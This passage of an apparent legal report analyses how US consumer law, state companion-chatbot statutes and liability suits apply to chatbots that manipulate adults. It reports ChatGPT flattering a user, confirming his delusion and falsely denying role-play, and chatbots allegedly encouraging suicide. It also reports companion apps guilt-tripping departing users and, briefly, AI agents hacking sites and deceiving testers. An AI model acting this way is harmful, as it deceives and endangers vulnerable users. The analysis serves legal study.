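A company can less easily defend itself by saying that the user chose to keep chatting if the user did not know the risk. Few people would expect an assistant's agreement to worsen a delusion, and someone who has a delusion may be unable to recognise what is happening. The longer the conversation has affected the user's judgement, the less reasonable it is to expect the user to end it.

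The company could also argue that millions of people benefit from a friendly assistant. The FTC could reply that only the benefits of the harmful feature count, not those of the whole product. An assistant that stopped confirming delusions could still draft letters and explain tax forms.

The FTC's powers are weaker than these broad tests suggest. It generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can order the company to stop, and it can seek penalties if the company disobeys. It can obtain refunds in some cases, but refunds do little for someone whose loss was not financial.

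### The FTC's inquiries into chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The inquiry focused on children and teenagers. The FTC asked how the companies tested for harm to them, limited their use and warned their parents, but it also asked how the companies made money from users' engagement and how they developed and approved characters. Those answers could help adults too, because outsiders rarely learn whether a company has trained its chatbot to keep people talking.

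On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of incidents in which AI models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. Curi (2026), relying on an unnamed source for the scope of the demands, reported in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify about their products, and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

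In *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". The subpoenas are not findings that either company broke the law, and nothing known about them suggests that emotional manipulation is a main subject. The marketing materials could still matter to chatbot users, because the FTC could compare the companies' safety promises with what they knew.

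The FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement made final in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to stop claiming that its chatbot performed like a lawyer unless it had evidence. It is much easier to prove that a company overstated what its chatbot could do than that the chatbot manipulated someone.

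### Florida's case against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer laws, many of which resemble Section 5. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Two of its ten counts concern only children or teenagers. The table shows how the other eight could apply to adults.

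| Legal claim | Main allegations relevant to adults |
|---|---|
| Unfair practices | OpenAI did not test ChatGPT adequately, and gave it features that promote compulsive use and false human emotions that win users' trust |
| Unconscionable practices | OpenAI imposed take-it-or-leave-it terms while misleading users about safety |
| Deceptive practices | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, abilities, testing and human characteristics |
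| Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI failed to take proper care in design, testing and warnings |
| Defective design and failure to warn | ChatGPT was more dangerous than ordinary consumers would expect, and OpenAI did not warn them |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct harmed public health and safety |

The allegation about human characteristics is the most relevant to companion chatbots. Florida argues that ChatGPT's emotional language and use of "I" lead people to confide in it and keep using it. Florida also says that some users who know they are talking to a machine may still think it is aware. But a ban on "I" would affect almost every chatbot, and the word alone probably doesn't mislead many adults. Florida's argument is stronger when applied to a chatbot that claims to care about a user.

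One of Florida's examples is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. Over weeks of conversation, he developed the delusion that he and ChatGPT had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him that he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one. Whenever he asked whether ChatGPT was role-playing, it assured him that it was not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

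These facts suit a deception claim unusually well. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to pay for help with a worthless theory and gave him false answers when he asked whether the theory was real. OpenAI could argue that a reasonable consumer would not have believed in the discovery, but Brooks asked about it, as a careful person might. Because he is Canadian, his experience is evidence of how ChatGPT behaves but not of an injury to a consumer in Florida.

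The Florida Attorney General also describes more serious cases. Zane Shamblin, aged 23, and Joshua Enneking killed themselves after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after the chatbot allegedly told him he was not crazy to suspect her of poisoning him. Private lawsuits over some of these deaths are separate from the state's case.

Florida says that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce training data and subscriptions. OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering update in April 2025, which is some evidence against a deliberate plan but also shows that the company knew about the problem. Florida may not need to prove a plan, because a company can face civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

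Some of the evidence is weaker. For example, Florida cites a study in which people who spent more time using ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less. That could be because ChatGPT makes people lonely, or because lonely people use it more. Florida also objects to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI might call this harmless exaggeration, but the FTC once rejected that defence from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". Together with the company's other exaggerated claims, the phrase made buyers more likely to believe the antenna was superior.

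The definition of unfairness may matter most to adults whose harm is emotional. Under one definition cited in the complaint, an unfair practice must conflict with established public policy and be either unethical or seriously harmful to consumers, so Florida might win without proving substantial injury. Florida also argues that it meets the three-part federal test, perhaps in case the court insists on it. Relying on the broader definition alone would be risky because state law requires Florida courts to give great weight to federal interpretations of Section 5.

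Florida's case could benefit free users as well as subscribers, because the state argues that people give valuable data in exchange for ChatGPT. It wants court orders to stop the practices and the misleading claims, plus damages, restitution, surrender of profits and civil penalties.

### The October 2026 lawsuits

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in the month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The suits rely on state consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the eight states' case concerns harm to children and the deception of adults.

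Eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the manipulation of adults as well as harm to teenagers. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the newsletter Platformer. Their argument resembles undue influence in English contract law, but that doctrine only lets a claimant undo a particular transaction, while the states can try to stop the practice for everyone.

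The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing. This claim is probably easier to prove because it depends on comparing OpenAI's public statements with its internal records, not on showing what happened in a user's mind.

The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models. A pause would respond to the states' separate complaints about AI agents that hacked other companies, but it would not change how the current ChatGPT talks to a user in distress.

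OpenAI's public reply was mostly about children. The company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also mentioned reminders to take a break and called for industry-wide state policies. OpenAI did not answer the claim that ChatGPT abuses adults' trust, although a press statement is not a legal defence.

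A settlement might also concentrate on children. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta had to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal shows that states can force a large company to change the design of its products, but adults would gain little from a similar deal with OpenAI unless the states insisted on protections for all ages.

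### The five situations under Section 5

The mattress buyer in the shopping situation has the strongest deception claim. An ordinary buyer would want to know about the seller's payment when judging the recommendation, and the FTC presumes that an omission is material if the company knew or should have known that buyers would want the information. The FTC (2016) also has a policy on advertising that people may not recognise as advertising. The FTC could order the assistant's provider to disclose such payments. However, the buyer could not sue under Section 5 and might not get a refund if the mattress was good.

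Unfairness is the better claim when an assistant encourages a user to die by suicide. The encouragement creates a grave risk to health, whether or not the user buys anything. A person in despair can't reasonably avoid a danger they did not expect from an assistant, and the encouragement has no benefit to offset the harm. The company would probably argue that the reply was a rare failure and that perfect prevention is impossible. The FTC would then have to show that the company lacked reasonable safeguards. If the company had advertised the assistant as safe for people in crisis, the FTC could also allege deception.

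The user with a delusion has a more plausible claim than under UK consumer law, because unfairness does not require a transactional decision. Unfairness still requires substantial injury. A false belief about the neighbours is unlikely to be enough, but a psychotic breakdown could be. The company would argue that the illness came first and that the user chose to continue. Both arguments would be weaker if the company's own tests had shown that the assistant tended to confirm delusions.

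The goodbye situation probably fails both tests. The user may have known that the companion app could not really be lonely, and could have closed it at any time. One lost hour is also a small injury. The FTC could argue that an hour lost by each of millions of people adds up to a substantial injury, but it would still have to show that they could not reasonably have left. It would have a stronger case if the app pleaded with people trying to cancel. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard for them to cancel.

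In the politics situation, the inaccurate claims about a candidate affect a vote, not a choice about a product, so they are unlikely to be material. The voter has also lost no money and suffered no injury to health. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, and the FTC limits its policy on disguised advertising to commercial speech. Parties to private lawsuits dispute whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's own words, but a federal agency that punished false statements about candidates would face obvious constitutional objections. As in the UK, the regulator could act against false advertising of the assistant's election answers, but this would not stop the assistant from repeating the same claims about the candidate.

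## US state laws on companion chatbots

More than a dozen US states have passed laws specifically about chatbots since 2025. Most of these laws set specific duties, so a state can enforce them without proving deception or substantial injury. For adults, however, they require little beyond a notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Most of the rules against emotional manipulation protect only minors.

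In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) compared 12 state laws and found that each imposes a few duties towards every user and additional ones towards minors. The table covers four of the states they studied, plus Utah and Texas, whose laws work differently.

| State | In force from | Duties towards every user | Extra duties towards minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | AI notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Ban on 12 types of unsafe feature, from 1 January 2027 | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day (up to $25,000 per violation of the ban for minors) |
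| California | 1 January 2026 | AI notice if users might be misled; suicide protocol | Break reminders and limits on sexual content; wider rules from 1 July 2027 | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Utah | 7 May 2025 | AI notice; limits on advertising and data sharing | None | State consumer agency: up to $2,500 per violation |
| Texas | 1 January 2026 | Ban on AI that intentionally aims to incite self-harm, violence or crime | None on manipulation | Attorney general: up to $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues |
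| Washington | 1 January 2027 | AI notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Hourly notices; limits on sexual content and engagement tricks | Attorney general; users can also sue for their losses, which a court may increase |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | AI notice if users might be misled; suicide protocol | Break reminders; limits on sexual content and engagement tricks | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

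### New York

New York regulates "AI companions", which N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700 defines as systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. To qualify, a system must remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Replika would probably qualify, but a general assistant that only answers questions probably would not, even if a user treats it as a best friend, because the definition depends on the system's design. The law also excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for research, technical assistance or efficiency. But an assistant that remembers a user's divorce and asks about it unprompted is harder to distinguish from a companion.

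*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025; full text in AGORA) gives operators, the companies that provide chatbots to the public, two duties towards users of any age. They must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, though these notices, like other AI labels, probably do little to prevent manipulation. The law gives users no right to sue, and any penalties go to a suicide prevention fund.

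New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it bans 12 categories of unsafe feature for minors only, including chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm. A suicidal adult in New York therefore has a right to a crisis referral, but no equally explicit protection from a chatbot that encourages suicide.

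### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that this definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people also use ChatGPT to talk about their lives. California's definition therefore fits actual use better than New York's.

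An operator must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It must also maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who mention either to a crisis service. The protocol requirement goes further than New York's law because it covers what the chatbot writes as well as what the user writes. But because the duty is to maintain a protocol, one harmful reply does not necessarily prove a breach. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

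Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and the $1,000 minimum helps people whose losses are small or hard to measure. But an adult manipulated by a chatbot can use this right only if the operator broke one of these duties and the breach caused the injury.

In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing 14 things to a child, including discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The law repeals SB 243's specific duties towards minors, apparently from 1 January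 2027, although most of the new duties start six months later.

Adults could benefit from Adam's Law because an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the child protections. An operator that chose the second option would have to stop its chatbot from discouraging adults, as well as children, from taking breaks. But unless it knew that a user was an adult, it would also have to switch off the chatbot's long-term memory for that user and limit them to two hours a day. Few companion apps are likely to accept those limits when phones and app stores will be able to tell them a user's age bracket. Even if one did, only a child or a parent acting for the child could sue under Adam's Law, and the civil penalties depend on the number of children affected. An adult would have to rely on the attorney general to seek a court order.

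### Utah

Utah's law covers only mental-health chatbots, but it gives their adult users protections that the companion laws lack. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) applies to a chatbot that holds conversations similar to those a person would have with a therapist, if either its supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. A companion app that promises friendship would often fall outside this definition. A general assistant could meet it if a reasonable person would expect the assistant to help them manage depression, but its supplier would surely dispute that.

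If the chatbot advertises a product in conversation, it must clearly label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The supplier may not use what someone has written to choose which products to advertise to them or how to present an advertisement, so it cannot advertise sleeping pills to a user because they mentioned insomnia. It also may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, and can share them only in limited circumstances. These rules address exploitation more directly than a notice that the chatbot is an AI, because they stop the supplier from using a person's weaknesses to sell to them.

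Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law. It can ask a court to order a supplier to pay injured consumers the money it received through a violation, but the law does not expressly let users sue. Suppliers have a separate defence to some professional-misconduct claims if they adopted and followed a suitable safety policy, according to Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*.

### Texas and the intent requirement

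Under the heading "Manipulation of human behavior", the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to commit self-harm, harm someone else or engage in crime. The law applies to every kind of AI system, so it covers general assistants whether or not they count as companions.

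The word "intentionally", reinforced by "aims", limits the ban. A company may release an assistant knowing that it sometimes encourages suicide, without wanting it to do so. Companies have almost no commercial reason to want users to die, though they have an obvious one to keep them using the product. The ban would suit a case against an extremist who built a chatbot to recruit people for violence. It is much less useful against a company that was careless, or that rewarded agreeable answers without considering how they would affect someone in despair.

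Other provisions make enforcement even harder. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company corrects the problem in that time and explains in writing how it did so. The law presumes that the company used reasonable care, and protects it from liability if someone else used its system in a prohibited way. A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing. That defence would encourage testing under a law about negligence, but it makes less sense here because the violation depends on intent, and testing is unlikely to reveal that a company intended to encourage suicide.

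The attorney general can investigate after a complaint and demand information about training data, outputs and safeguards. Users cannot sue. An earlier version of the Texas bill had a second section on manipulation, which would have prohibited AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices. That section would have covered more of the manipulation adults face, but the enacted chapter omits it.

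### Washington, Oregon and the other laws of 2026

Washington has the most precise rule against the kind of pressure De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete their account. The same requirement covers appeals to buy gifts to keep the relationship going. These rules apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed at minors. Yet in its findings, the legislature recognises that such chatbots may influence the beliefs, feelings and behaviour of users in general.

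Washington's definition of a companion chatbot is similar to California's but does not mention social needs, so a general assistant that can sustain a relationship over several conversations probably qualifies. For adult users, the operator must regularly disclose that the chatbot is an AI and take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human. The operator's suicide protocol must include reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm.

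A violation automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), users may recover their actual losses, possibly tripled, but unlike in California, there is no fixed minimum. The Act allows private claims only for injury to business or property. Someone who paid for a subscription might therefore have a claim, but a bereaved family or a person with a psychological injury would generally need to rely on other law.

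Oregon allows claims for a wider range of injuries but covers fewer chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) describes its definition of a chatbot as narrower than those of California and Washington because it depends on how a chatbot behaves rather than what it can do. The law firm Miller Nash notes that private lawsuits are the only way to enforce the law. Operators must publish how clinical best practice informs their response when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a crisis referral. PolicyRisk's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026) lists the restrictions on guilt-inducing messages among the protections for minors.

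Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions. According to Eichen and Leong, these cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation, even if it is not designed for companionship. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify. The Idaho and Nebraska laws take effect in July 2027, according to WashU Law. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island extend their crisis protocols to users who talk about harming other people or imminent violence.

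### Objections and replies

Critics mainly object that the laws are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that New York's new law for minors leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. In *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke similarly objected to undefined terms. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, the libertarian Reason Foundation asked for objective requirements on specific product features and a narrow defence for companies that comply in good faith.

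The New York sponsors replied mainly by stressing the need for protection. Senator Kristen Gonzalez said the law put "real guardrails" on how chatbots talk to children, and Assemblymember Alex Bores called it the strongest such law in the country. Neither statement answers Gluck's point, though vagueness is a better objection to some rules than to others. A company may reasonably wonder how much praise is excessive, but it can easily test whether its chatbot acts hurt when someone says goodbye.

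Industry was divided over these laws. In April 2026 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed the bill that became Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". OpenAI supported the bill. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the package of children's laws, he defended it by saying that parents "can't compete" with technology companies' engineering and algorithms.

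The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto a different law in the package, on addictive social media. According to Lecher, the group argued that the law defined addictive features so broadly that it would cut young people off from essential information. Chatbot laws raise a related problem for adults, who may have to prove their age before discussing something private. Safeguards in California and New York reduce this loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. According to Eichen and Leong, California's proposed rules allow facial analysis and identity documents, but also methods that reveal only whether a person is a minor. New York requires companies to offer an option that does not rely on government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

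Newsom's argument about parents explains why children need help, but it doesn't justify letting companies use the same guilt-tripping on adults. Legislators may have expected limits on what adults can hear to face stronger constitutional objections.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state AI laws by passing a federal statute. In 2025 it considered a proposal in the budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The proposal was still pending when Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas law, and his message, published by the Office of the Texas Governor, shows that he did not know whether Texas would be able to enforce it. The Senate then removed the proposal from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

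According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. Under the order, states with onerous AI rules could also lose federal funding. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply with these laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

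According to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), the White House published a framework in March 2026 for federal legislation that would override state laws, and more than 50 Republicans objected to Trump's plans. Intelligibberish later reported that the task force had not sued over any state AI law by early April. In late October, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. No federal statute appears to have overridden the state chatbot laws by early December 2026.

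The executive order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. If Congress took the same approach, states could lose their rules for adults while keeping those for minors.

### The five situations under the state laws

These laws were most clearly written for the suicide situation. If the assistant counts as a companion and its operator has no suicide protocol, the operator breaks the law in New York and California, and from January will also break it in Washington and Oregon. An injured user could also sue in California and Oregon. The user's position is weaker if the operator had a reasonable protocol that failed. The Texas ban would apply only if someone had intended the assistant to encourage self-harm, and Utah's chapter on mental-health chatbots does not require a suicide protocol.

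In the goodbye situation, a 17-year-old in Washington would have almost exactly the protection needed, but the adult user has none. The notice shown every three hours would not interrupt the conversation, because the user stays for only one more hour. An adult in California might benefit if the operator applied the protections for children to all users.

Of these statutes, only Utah's could help the mattress buyer, and only if the assistant was a mental-health chatbot rather than an ordinary shopping assistant. If such a chatbot recommended a mattress to someone who asked for help with insomnia, its supplier would have to label any advertisement and disclose the seller's payment.

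None of these laws directly forbids an assistant to confirm an adult's delusion. Regular reminders that the assistant is an AI would not correct what it tells the user about the neighbours. Connecticut's and Rhode Island's crisis protocols could apply if the user spoke of attacking the neighbours, but the delusion would already be dangerous by then.

None of these laws helps the voter, because a company can give every required notice and maintain a good suicide protocol while its assistant makes inaccurate claims about a candidate.

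## US lawsuits over harm to adult users

Adults seriously harmed by a chatbot can sue its provider under general liability law, and if they die, their families can sue. These claims do not depend on a purchase, on the user's age or on whether the chatbot counts as a companion. But it is still unclear how well they work. By early December 2026 no lawsuit over harm to an adult user appears to have reached a verdict, and the most important ruling so far came in a case about a 14-year-old.

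### What claimants must prove

Most of the suits combine the same few claims. The rules vary between states, and most of the adults' cases are in California.

- Defective design: The claimant must show that the chatbot is a product and that its design was defective and caused the injury. The company can be liable even if it took reasonable care. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. On the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater.

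- Failure to warn: The company must have given no adequate warning of a risk that it knew about, or that experts could have known about at the time. The claimant must also show that a warning would have prevented the harm.

- Negligence: The company must have owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonably careful company would, and caused the harm as a result. This claim can succeed even if the chatbot is a service and not a product.

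- Wrongful death: Close relatives can claim for their own losses if the company's wrongful conduct caused the death. The estate can also bring the claims that the person who died could have brought.

### The Garcia ruling

Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, after using Character.AI for ten months, mostly to talk to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed all but one of the claims to proceed (*Order*, 2025). At that stage, before hearing any evidence, a court must assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death.

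The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, to which product liability does not apply. Courts do not generally treat words or ideas as products, and earlier courts had rejected claims that blamed violence on the ideas in video games. But a Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app distracted drivers. Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

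This distinction is hard to apply to manipulation because a chatbot's human mannerisms consist largely of words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but a claimant could argue that about almost anything a chatbot writes. An adult claimant would probably do better to focus on features that exist apart from any particular message, such as the chatbot's memory or its failure to end dangerous conversations.

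Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas, and the company compared its chatbots to video game characters without showing that the chatbots do the same. Conway also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to AI. Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so she could have decided otherwise later.

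Her reasoning about negligence would apply equally to adults. Character Technologies had no custody of Setzer and so no special duty to prevent his suicide. But by releasing the app, it allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control, and that was enough for a duty of care.

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida this claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct had been directed at Setzer, not his mother. Because a chatbot can't touch anyone, the contact requirement is an obstacle for someone whom a companion app deliberately made miserable, even though this may be the first claim they think of. Other states are less strict about contact but still require outrageous conduct and severe distress.

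The parties agreed to settle on 7 January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. As a result, no jury decided what caused Setzer's death, and other courts are free to disagree with Conway. Law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope.

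### The adults' cases against OpenAI

On 6 November 2025 two law firms filed seven suits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Six concern adults. In February the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped these seven with five others, including suits by Adam Raine's parents and the estate of Suzanne Adams. A single judge in San Francisco can now manage the questions the cases share, but each case can still have its own trial. The order paused the cases until that judge was appointed.

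| Claimant | Alleged harm | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of Zane Shamblin, 23 | Delusions and suicide | California, coordinated |
| Wife of Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Delusions and suicide | California, coordinated |
| Mother of Joshua Enneking | Delusions and suicide | California, coordinated |
| Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusions | California, coordinated |
| Hannah Madden, 32, and Jacob Irwin, 30 (separate suits) | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | California, coordinated |
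| Estate of Suzanne Adams, 83 | Killed by her son, whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly intensified | California, coordinated |
| Estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | Delusions and suicide | Federal court in San Francisco |

In their request for coordination, the claimants allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent. They point to its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its exaggerated agreement and its tendency to prolong conversations. The seven suits and the Raine case all concern GPT-4o and harm that occurred in or after April 2025. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the product defect claims could fail, but the negligence claims could continue.

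Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to GPT-4o, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). As part of their negligence claim, they argue that OpenAI broke California's criminal laws against manslaughter and against deliberately encouraging suicide. The law on encouraging suicide raises the same problem of intention as the UK's Online Safety Act, but the rest of the negligence claim does not require intention.

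Brooks, whose belief in a mathematical discovery also appears in Florida's suit against OpenAI, is suing for his own injuries. His case could help show what compensation an adult can get for a delusion that did not lead to a death. Courts are often cautious about claims for psychological injury without physical injury, although California allows some negligence claims for serious emotional distress.

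Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of her son, Soelberg, and helped direct them at her. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate in the federal case, alleges that ChatGPT told him that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. The firm also argues that OpenAI had already programmed ChatGPT to take preventive action on other topics. If true, this would help show that a safer design was possible.

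OpenAI asked the federal court to pause or dismiss the Soelberg suit because of the Adams case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News. The state case is mainly about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is mainly about whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Hagens Berman correctly describes the ruling as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but Seeborg did not decide whether the claims against OpenAI were sound.

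Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five new private complaints in one week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits that month over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other people's mental health. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families in the coordinated cases do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

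### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The First Amendment may be the broadest defence, because it could defeat every claim based on what a chatbot wrote. Character Technologies argued that the Garcia case resembled failed lawsuits over music, films, television and video games, as quoted in slides from George Mason University (2026). It also argued that damages would restrict the public's right to receive speech. FIRE (2025), a free-speech group, supported an appeal in the case and stressed how widely people use AI to communicate and find information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the group called Conway's analysis "cursory". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticised the ruling in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025).

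The critics are right that an adult who asks a chatbot about euthanasia or a banned political party has an interest in hearing the answer, whether or not a person wrote it. Companies that feared large damages might stop their chatbots from discussing such subjects at all.

But protected speech can still lead to liability. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressured her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her First Amendment defence. Minnesota's highest court, however, held in 2014 that a ban on encouraging suicide was unconstitutional, although the state could punish assisting it. If these principles apply to chatbots, a company might be liable for sustained pressure on one vulnerable person but not for a general discussion of suicide.

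A claim about design is safer for claimants than one about content, but the two can be hard to separate. Requiring a chatbot to end a conversation with someone in crisis seems to be a safety rule, while requiring it to agree less often comes closer to telling a company what its chatbot should say. The claimants would reply that OpenAI was not expressing a view when ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg, since it would have agreed with many other users who believed the opposite.

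### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protects a social network from most claims over its users' posts. It applies less clearly to chatbots because the law treats anyone who is even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it, and a chatbot generates its own replies.

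A company could argue that a chatbot's replies come from users' prompts and the human writing in its training data. This argument seems weak where the chatbot has written new sentences, but stronger where it quotes a forum post it found online. Characters that users design are harder to classify, though Garcia alleged that even these rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

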